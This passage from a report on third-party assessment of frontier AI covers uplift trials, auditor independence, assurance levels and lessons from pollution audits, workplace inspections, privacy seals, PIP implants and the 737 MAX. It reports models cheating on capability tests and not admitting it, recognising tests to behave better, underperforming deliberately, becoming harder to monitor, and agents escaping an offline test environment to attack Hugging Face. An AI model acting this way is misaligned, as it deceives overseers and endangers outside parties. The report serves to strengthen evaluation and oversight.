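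The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks that formed the core of the process. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

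The trial's result is somewhat reassuring about the novices and models it tested. So few people finished that the main comparison is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. A tenfold increase looks very unlikely, but participants' progress through the intermediate steps suggests that there was a modest one.

The trial also illustrates weak elicitation, the failure to draw out everything a model can do. Participants struggled to get accurate answers on the task that required the model to analyse genetic sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Their clumsy prompting is a legitimate part of a test of what novices can achieve, but it makes the model look safer than it is if the claim is about the most that the model could contribute to anyone's project. A skilled biologist with the same tools, or a novice with a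 later model, might have got more help.

### When models cheat on the test

Cheating usually makes a model look more able on capability tests than it is. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit in which the security company Dreadnode tested 22 frontier models on 23 hacking tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some cheated by searching the internet for published solutions. Cheating inflated individual models' scores by up to five times.

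When the researchers listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating took forms that are harder to forbid in advance.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of AISI's capability evaluations. In the cybersecurity tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to *最新安全评估报告* by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026). The models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked. AISI's staff check the runs by hand before publishing capability results, so that cheating does not count as success.

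Checking for cheating by hand takes time, and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks and automatically records when a model uses one. This reliably detects when a model uses a planted loophole, but the model may still find others. NIST, the US standards agency, expects that cheating may become a larger threat to tests as models get better at finding new ways to cheat.

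A published pass rate therefore establishes little unless the assessor has audited for cheating. Cheating can also cause harm outside the test. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 20% of the systems submitted for certification are unsafe, and a test catches 80% of the unsafe ones but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 40 unsafe and 720 safe ones pass. A system that passes therefore has about a 5% chance of being unsafe, down from 20% before the test.

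Suppose some unsafe models detect the test and behave better during it, so that it catches only 40% of unsafe systems.

| Out of 1,000 applicants | Number | Pass if the test catches 80% | Pass if it catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems | 200 | 40 | 120 |
| Safe systems | 800 | 720 | 720 |
| Chance that a system that passed is unsafe | | 5% | 14% |

Passing the weaker test is still some evidence that a system is safe, but the certificate has lost most of its value. Failing is also less informative, since half of the systems that fail the weaker test are safe, compared with a third under the better one. The weaker test also gives producers of unsafe systems more incentive to apply. In the earlier example, where a certificate costs 10 and raises the price of an unsafe system by 60, a producer with a 60% chance of passing would gain 26 on average by applying.

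The 40% figure is illustrative, and the true effect of test recognition will vary with the model and the test. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that it may cause tests to systematically underestimate the risk of the most capable systems. They also report the view of the evaluator METR that capability tests before release are no longer enough to hold developers to account. More trials of the same kind would not help, because a model that recognises the test can pass three million trials as easily as 300. Assessors can make recognition harder by building tests from real tasks and running them unannounced.

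A second test helps if its weaknesses differ from the first's. If two independent tests each catch 80% of unsafe systems, only 8 unsafe systems and 648 safe ones pass both, and the chance that a certified system is unsafe falls to about 1%. If each test catches only 40%, that chance is still 10%. If unsafe models recognise both tests by the same clues, the second adds almost nothing. Outside assessors should therefore be able to devise their own methods as well as repeat the developer's.

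### Keeping results up to date

A test result applies to the version that the assessor tested. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%, so anyone who relied on the old figure would have overestimated how often the new model cheated. An update can also make a model worse. New versions arrive quickly. Gray Swan's tracker lists five model reports dated between 10 and 18 November 2026.

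Assessors can rerun an automated test after every update, but they cannot repeat an eight-week laboratory trial each time. Hong and colleagues published the results of one such trial almost six months after it ended. A sensible compromise is to run automated tests on every version and repeat the laboratory trials when the automated results change markedly.

The expiry conditions that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits would also suit test results. Besides a new version of the model, they could include a change to its safeguards, access to new tools, or a new group of users. An expiry date alone is a crude substitute, because a newly published method of attack could make the results out of date the day after the assessor signs the report, even if the model has not changed.

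Monitoring after release addresses several of these problems. A service that handles 1.2 billion requests a week receives three million real ones in about 25 minutes. Failures too rare for any laboratory to find will turn up, if someone notices and reports them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that aviation and medicine have established systems for such reports, while the United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures.

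Failures may also become harder to notice. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than they had expected. Monitoring also usually finds a failure after it has happened. That is acceptable for a wrong answer the developer can correct the next day, but for a disaster that must not happen even once, the evidence of safety has to come before release.

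## Independence, access and levels of assurance

Few people who rely on an assessment can repeat the tests, so they have to judge the conclusion partly by whether the assessor was free to report bad news and had enough access to find it. In AI, it is hard for an assessor to have both independence and access. A developer's own staff see almost everything but have an interest in a good result, while most outsiders have no such interest but see only what any customer sees. Outsiders who want to see more usually need the developer's permission, and may then hesitate to offend the developer.

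### What independence means

To be financially independent, an assessor must not be paid a fee that depends on the result. It should not own shares in the company, and should avoid relying on one client for a large part of its income. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, according to Brundage and colleagues, who suspect that AI may need a higher one because it has so few frontier developers. An assessor that worked only for frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would need at least seven clients to stay under 15% and eleven to stay under 10%, and there may not be eleven. A firm with many other customers can meet the limit easily, but it may know less about frontier models.

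Selling advice also ties an assessor to the company it assesses. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that reviews safety controls it helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so has an interest in strict entry requirements for assessors. The concern is still sound, and the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers already forbid such advice.

Career ties can compromise an auditor's independence, as contracts can. Someone who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please it, and someone who recently left may still hold its shares. Brundage and colleagues therefore want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. They would still let a recent employee do a narrow technical task on an audit, but not lead it, because long cooling-off periods would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. Lead auditors would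 hold no direct stake in the company, and everyone else would disclose theirs. They admit that a lead auditor could still act as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work.

An assessor without any such ties can still produce a misleading report if the developer controls the scope, the timing or the publication. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, gives New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools as an example of poor scope. The law requires audits of these tools, but it seems to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much. The Center warns that a badly designed system of assessment could miss the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. A law could easily protect companies in this way if it shielded developers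 from lawsuits in return for a shallow audit.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes developers as bringing in assessors at the "times and depths" most likely to produce useful results. Developers know when a model is ready to test, so they may well choose sensibly, but the same freedom lets them call assessors in too late to delay a release, or keep them away from a model they are worried about.

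Publication is harder to settle because developers have some good reasons to ask for a delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This is sensible for a security flaw, since early publication would help attackers. Without a deadline, though, a developer could suppress findings by delaying publication indefinitely. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and comment on draft findings at set points. Its objections would go on record, and the auditors would keep control of the conclusions.

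### When the audited company pays

A fixed fee does not remove the pressure to be lenient, because the assessor usually wants the next contract too. Suppose an assessor makes a profit of 100,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep it as a client for five years. If an honest but harsh report would end the relationship, writing it would cost the assessor 500,000. A lenient report might have a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure might cost the assessor 5 million in lost business, for an expected loss of 250,000. Honesty becomes the more profitable choice only when the chance of exposure rises above 10%.

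Few assessors would make this calculation deliberately. Brundage and colleagues point out that the bias can be unconscious, and many decisions in an audit are close enough for a small bias to matter. An auditor may accept a weak explanation, or describe a serious fault as an opportunity for improvement.

Developers can also shop for a lenient assessor, and this works even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each assessor independently has a 20% chance of passing a borderline system. A developer that quietly approaches five has a 67% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵), and can publish only that result. If some assessors are known to be lenient, the developer can go straight to one of them, and lenient firms take business from strict ones.

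In frontier AI, the need for access can put as much pressure on an assessor as money does. An evaluator that charges nothing still needs the developer's goodwill to test the next model, and its reputation and research may depend on that testing. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may discourage findings or disclosures that could threaten future access. Assessors may also fear a lawsuit from a company whose share price falls after a bad report. Since they usually have much less money than the developers, they might sensibly decline to assess the riskiest systems, which most need an outside check.

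### Ways to reduce the pressure

The easiest remedy for conflicts of interest is to disclose them. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluators, requires them to reveal potential conflicts, including financial dependence on the company they evaluate. This helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but assessors still want developers to hire them again. Standard contract terms make it harder for developers to shop around for an assessor, because they can no longer pick the firm that asks for the least access. Requiring developers to disclose every assessor they hire, including any they drop, would help more.

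Someone other than the AI developer could pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, funds run by regulators, levies on the industry and fees from large business customers. They see insurers as a natural source of funding because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. But the policy limit caps those losses, so an insurer has little financial reason to investigate a catastrophe it does not cover. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model, since there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat is a rare source of such evidence.

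The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, combines several of these remedies in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit.

In the example above, this would remove most of the 500,000 that an auditor loses by being honest, because the developer would no longer decide who gets the next job. It would also stop a developer from trying five auditors and keeping the best result. But an auditor that gets its work from a rota has less to gain from being thorough, so someone would have to check the quality of its audits, for example by having a second auditor repeat some of them with the same access.

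The weak point is that developers choose whether to join. A developer that expects a bad audit can stay out, and a large member could threaten to leave and take its fees with it. The clearinghouse would also need protection from politicians. The Federation of American Scientists favours private auditors under public oversight partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. A federal clearinghouse could have the same problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest several sources of funding for their own proposed oversight body, a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and a role for more than one government in appointing the board.

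### Degrees of access

An assessor with access only to the public product can try whatever a customer can. This is enough to count wrong answers or find ways around the safeguards, but it is a poor way to measure the worst a model could do, because a refusal may mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that a filter blocked the answer.

Developers can solve that problem by giving assessors a special connection that lets them switch off the filters, compare several versions of the model, and read its written reasoning and the scores it gives to possible next words. Specialists still call this "black-box" access if the assessors cannot see inside the model. "White-box" access includes the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and the activity inside the model as it runs. "Grey-box" access lies between the two. Access to internals can help assessors investigate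 whether a model is deliberately underperforming on a test, which its answers alone may not reveal.

Access to the organisation gives assessors information that a complete copy of the model would not. Training logs and records of computing use may reveal an undisclosed large training run. Incident reports show what has already gone wrong. Minutes, decision logs and any board papers help auditors find out why managers approved a release, and interviews help them check whether staff follow the written procedure.

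When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. White-box and grey-box access were rare, and companies often updated their systems without inviting assessors back.

Developers have secrets to protect. Anyone who stole a model's weights would be able to run it without its safeguards, and a leaked method could be very valuable to a rival. Company mergers offer some tested ways to share confidential material, such as a "clean team" whose members may see it but take no part in decisions where having seen it would create a conflict of interest. AI developers could let auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops, and divide the most sensitive material among several people. Contracts could make auditors liable for leaks.

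A secure test environment should hide the model from the assessor and the assessor's test questions from the developer. OpenMined, which makes software for such environments, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Cryptography may eventually allow some checks without any disclosure. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, for instance that a model with a certain digital fingerprint has a stated property. These proofs still require too much computation to be practical for large models. They also cover only statements specified in advance, whereas an auditor who is free to explore may notice something unexpected.

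If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. This is stricter than the rule for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, who postpone the audit until they and the company agree on access. Publishing a refusal at least warns the public, who would learn nothing from a postponed audit.

### The eight principles of *Frontier AI Auditing*

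Brundage and colleagues organise their plan for audits of frontier developers around eight principles:

1. Audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.
2. Auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and management, rather than one model.
3. Every audit has a stated level of assurance, so that readers know how confident the auditors are.
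4. Auditors get deep access under conditions that protect the company's secrets.
5. Checks continue after the first report. Auditors might review management once or twice a year, look again after a major release or incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically.
6. Auditors are independent and expert, and bring in specialists where they lack a skill.
7. Methods are rigorous. Auditors set their criteria in advance, choose their own tests and record enough for another auditor to repeat the work.
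8. Reports are clear about scope, confidence, conclusions and reasons. The board sees the full report, and the public gets a summary that the auditors confirm is fair.

The second principle departs furthest from current practice, in which assessors mostly test single models. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit can be accurate about what it examined and still misjudge the company. Auditors might approve the flagship product while the firm runs a less guarded model internally, or approve a system the week before engineers give it a new tool. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when an agent combines many harmless steps into a harmful action. The public service may also be secure while a thief could still copy the weights from the training computers.

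To check the first principle, Brundage and colleagues compared their four kinds of risk with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. These four kinds covered every case except those that involved other types of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those without very significant harm. The comparison is a useful test against past incidents, but the database cannot include kinds of disaster that have not happened yet. The four kinds also leave out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

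### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is. Auditors at AAL-3 could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The levels differ mainly in what the auditors still accept without verifying.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors check | What they take on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
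|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One system, with some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | One or more systems, plus samples of tests, logs and decisions | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
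| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any model, training run or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus the hardware and the checking tools themselves | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

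At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, read the documents the company supplies and interview a few key staff. They can find a glaring gap between a company's policy and its paperwork, but will probably miss a gap between the paperwork and what people at the company do. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

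AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, ask staff in several departments how they make decisions, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can reveal carelessness or a habit of reporting only favourable results, but it would not reveal a secret training run.

AAL-3 closes most of that gap. Auditors stay for years, may look at anything, and follow major decisions as managers make them. By tracking how the company uses its computers, they can rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. But Brundage and colleagues accept that a very suspicious reader would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high, because a determined company might tamper with the monitoring itself.

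AAL-4 borrows from arms control. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as checking compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Several separate teams would inspect sites without warning and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Employees could earn a reward for reporting hidden computers.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that large investments begin soon, and they call their cost estimates highly uncertain.

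The scale is most useful for guarding against overclaiming, because auditors who use it must list what they did not verify. Some of its contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would gain from more demand for audits, which is a reason to treat the recommended minimum with some caution. This interest is less of a reason to doubt their account of what a short audit misses, since that account reflects badly on work several of them already do.

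A shortage of staff may limit auditing more than a shortage of money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They estimate that Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, has 15 to 20 staff. An audit that occupied six of them for several months would take up roughly a third of its workforce.

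### METR and OpenAI

In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that METR found several new weaknesses. OpenAI has since widened the system's coverage.

Nobody could have run this test on the public product, because customers never see the monitoring. The test is good evidence that deeper access reveals faults that matter, and that a developer will sometimes let an outsider publish them. It is weaker evidence about the industry, because OpenAI had to agree to the test, and a company with worse monitoring might have refused.

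The second event concerned the employees who give assessors much of their information. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact while it investigated an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR, and added that talking to METR was his job.

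OpenAI disputes the researchers' account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email, which she said the company had let her do for recruiting.

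Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and an employee who works with assessors handles many. But if staff believe they could be dismissed for speaking frankly to an assessor, interviews become much less useful, whatever the true reason for these dismissals. A written rule on what employees may tell assessors would protect both the company and its employees, especially if someone outside the company settled disputes about it.

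The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. Its work with METR continued. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements for staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. The protocols cover scope, secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

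The depth of this access is disputed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot does not meet the promise, but praises the choice of assessors and welcomes it as a voluntary step by OpenAI.

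Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives some of the terms on which its staff will work at OpenAI. Six of them will spend four months there, with access limited to an agreed scope, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and use inside the company. The pilot is longer and broader than a typical AAL-1 audit, though it concentrates on one kind of risk. OpenAI has also agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so the assessors should be free to tell people if the agreed scope is too narrow.

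## Results of third-party assessment in other fields

Outside assessment of frontier AI is too new to have much of a track record. Other industries have used outside assessors for decades, and in a few cases researchers have measured the results, which vary widely. Pollution auditors in India became much more honest, but untrustworthy websites held one privacy seal more often than trustworthy ones did.

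### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original rules, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board.

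Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and factories all agreed the scheme's audits were unreliable, even though its rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new licence every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

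Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that began in 2009. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed these audits. The researchers placed 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
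- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The threat from a 20% chance of a re-check grows with the number of readings an auditor invents. If each reading had an independent 20% chance, an auditor who invented ten would face an 89% chance that a college re-measured at least one of them.

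In the last season of the experiment, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported most readings as just under the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than an excellent result.

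| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false passes. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where they had the new incentives, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

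Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the four economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

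The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Honest audits changed behaviour at these plants because the regulator was likely to punish them for what the audits revealed. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's electricity. For plants less than 50% over the limit, the figure was under 10%.

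The finding about honesty is stronger than the finding about pollution. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the estimated reduction in pollution by almost half, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

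The researchers also could not tell which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time. The changes probably depend on each other. Without random assignment, for instance, a factory could still look for a lenient auditor no matter who held the money. Two years is also short, and the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors later.

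Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could choose who audited whom. India's 2025 national rules are less clear. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* describes random assignment and strict bans on links between auditors and the companies they audit. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire auditors themselves to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines. State pollution boards may also lack the staff to act on honest reports, since 5,671 of their 11,562 posts were vacant.

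The experiment supports proposals to have someone other than the developer choose and pay AI auditors. The experiment's design would need some changes for AI, because an auditor can learn to measure wastewater at a new factory in a day but may need months to understand a frontier developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when the auditor has to learn a complicated business.

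### Workplace inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, sends public officials to inspect workplaces, which avoids the question of who pays the assessor. From 1996 to 2006, it randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that were not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the chance of staying in business.

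In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) explained why the team counted compensation claims instead of using employers' injury logs. Inspectors often make a company keep better records, so its logs can show more injuries after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. Anyone who judges AI audits by the number of incidents developers report could likewise mistake better reporting for worse safety.

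A larger study of federal inspections, summarised in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, initially found a smaller effect. Across 13,251 workplaces, those selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years than those not selected, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. About a fifth of the selected workplaces were never inspected, and about a quarter of those not selected were inspected later, which would make the measured difference smaller than the true effect of an inspection. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years, and that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

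Inspections seem to have a modest benefit. However, the inspectors in these studies were officials who could issue penalties and had no clients to lose, so the results support public inspection more directly than private certification.

Levine also described how a voluntary scheme can look effective even if it does nothing. Members of a federal programme for safe employers have injury rates far below the average for their industries, but a low rate is a condition of joining. Even if the programme's methods did nothing, some firms that tried them would have fewer injuries that year by luck, and only those firms could join, so members would look safer than other firms. A voluntary AI certificate could look effective for the same reason if careful developers are the ones that apply.

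### Privacy seals on websites

A voluntary scheme can also attract the wrong applicants. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a private body that certified their privacy practices for an annual fee of up to $7,999. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular sites using data from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software gave each site a different email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the programs it found to check for spyware.

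| | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. Here, about one in 590 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with one in 264 untrustworthy sites. Visitors should therefore have trusted a site slightly less if it had the seal.

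Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, the process that drives good cars out of the lemons market. A seal adds little to an honest site with a good name but helps a dubious one a lot if visitors trust the seal. A strict certifier would reject dubious sites, but TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years and had concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints received since January 2003 required any member to change its practices.

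Visitors should eventually have learned to ignore the seal, leaving sites with no reason to buy it. Edelman suggests that visitors learned slowly, so TRUSTe could rely for years on the reputation of its early members. SiteAdvisor later considered all 28 sites certified as of January 1998 trustworthy, but did not consider 3.4% of the 1,554 sites certified as of January 2006 trustworthy. This comparison assumes that sites had not changed their behaviour by the time SiteAdvisor assessed them.

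TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. TRUSTe's standards also covered privacy, whereas SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and spyware, so a site could meet the standards and fail the tests. The seal on such a site would still mislead a visitor who took it as a sign of general honesty. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason for some caution about the choice of measure. But in 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 of its promised yearly reviews, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

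A competing seal from BBBOnLine required more detailed checks, which kept applicants waiting. Only three of its 287 sites in the study (1%) were untrustworthy, but with so few sites, the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. BBBOnLine later closed the scheme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined, while the laxer certifier continued operating.

### PIP breast implants

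Under the European rules of the 1990s and 2000s, a manufacturer needed a certificate from a "notified body", a government-approved private assessor, to sell breast implants. The manufacturer chose and paid the assessor. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used TÜV Rheinland, the German group whose Japanese arm now certifies AI management systems.

PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested, according to the facts set out by the EU's Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). The advance notice meant PIP's staff could hide the evidence before the assessors arrived. The patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have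 revealed the fraud.

The French regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, when it inspected PIP's factory after reports that an unusual number of its implants had ruptured. By then roughly 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland's assessors had looked at the documents and procedures for one product while PIP made another. The Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although it had to do whatever was necessary once it had evidence of a problem. An assessor paid by the manufacturer and competing for its business had little reason to do more than the rules required. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it. Germany's highest civil court dismissed the patient's claim in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

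The European Union has since tightened the rules. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and normally to test samples of the product. The equivalent fraud in AI would be to show assessors one model and sell another, or to switch on extra safeguards during testing.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing selected and paid the employees who did this work on the 737 MAX, so the arrangement was closer to first-party assessment with government approval than to third-party assessment.

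The Boeing 737 MAX had a new software function called MCAS, which could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on flights in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but important FAA officials did not know this and based their view of the aircraft on an earlier, milder version. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in its final report (2020) that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that delegation had created conflicts of interest. The committee also published a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did delegated work said they had felt undue pressure. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

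The FAA had relied on delegation for decades while American air travel became extremely safe, so delegation alone does not fully explain this case. It also has an obvious advantage, since the people who design an aircraft usually understand it best. Here, the FAA depended on the company to tell it when a system had changed enough to need another look, and the company did not do so properly. Congress's 2020 reforms kept delegation but gave the FAA a say over which employees do the work and introduced fines for supervisors who interfere with them.

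Frontier AI has a similar shortage of outside experts, so regulators may well be tempted to delegate. If they did, they would need a way to learn about major changes without relying entirely on the developer to judge which changes are major.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

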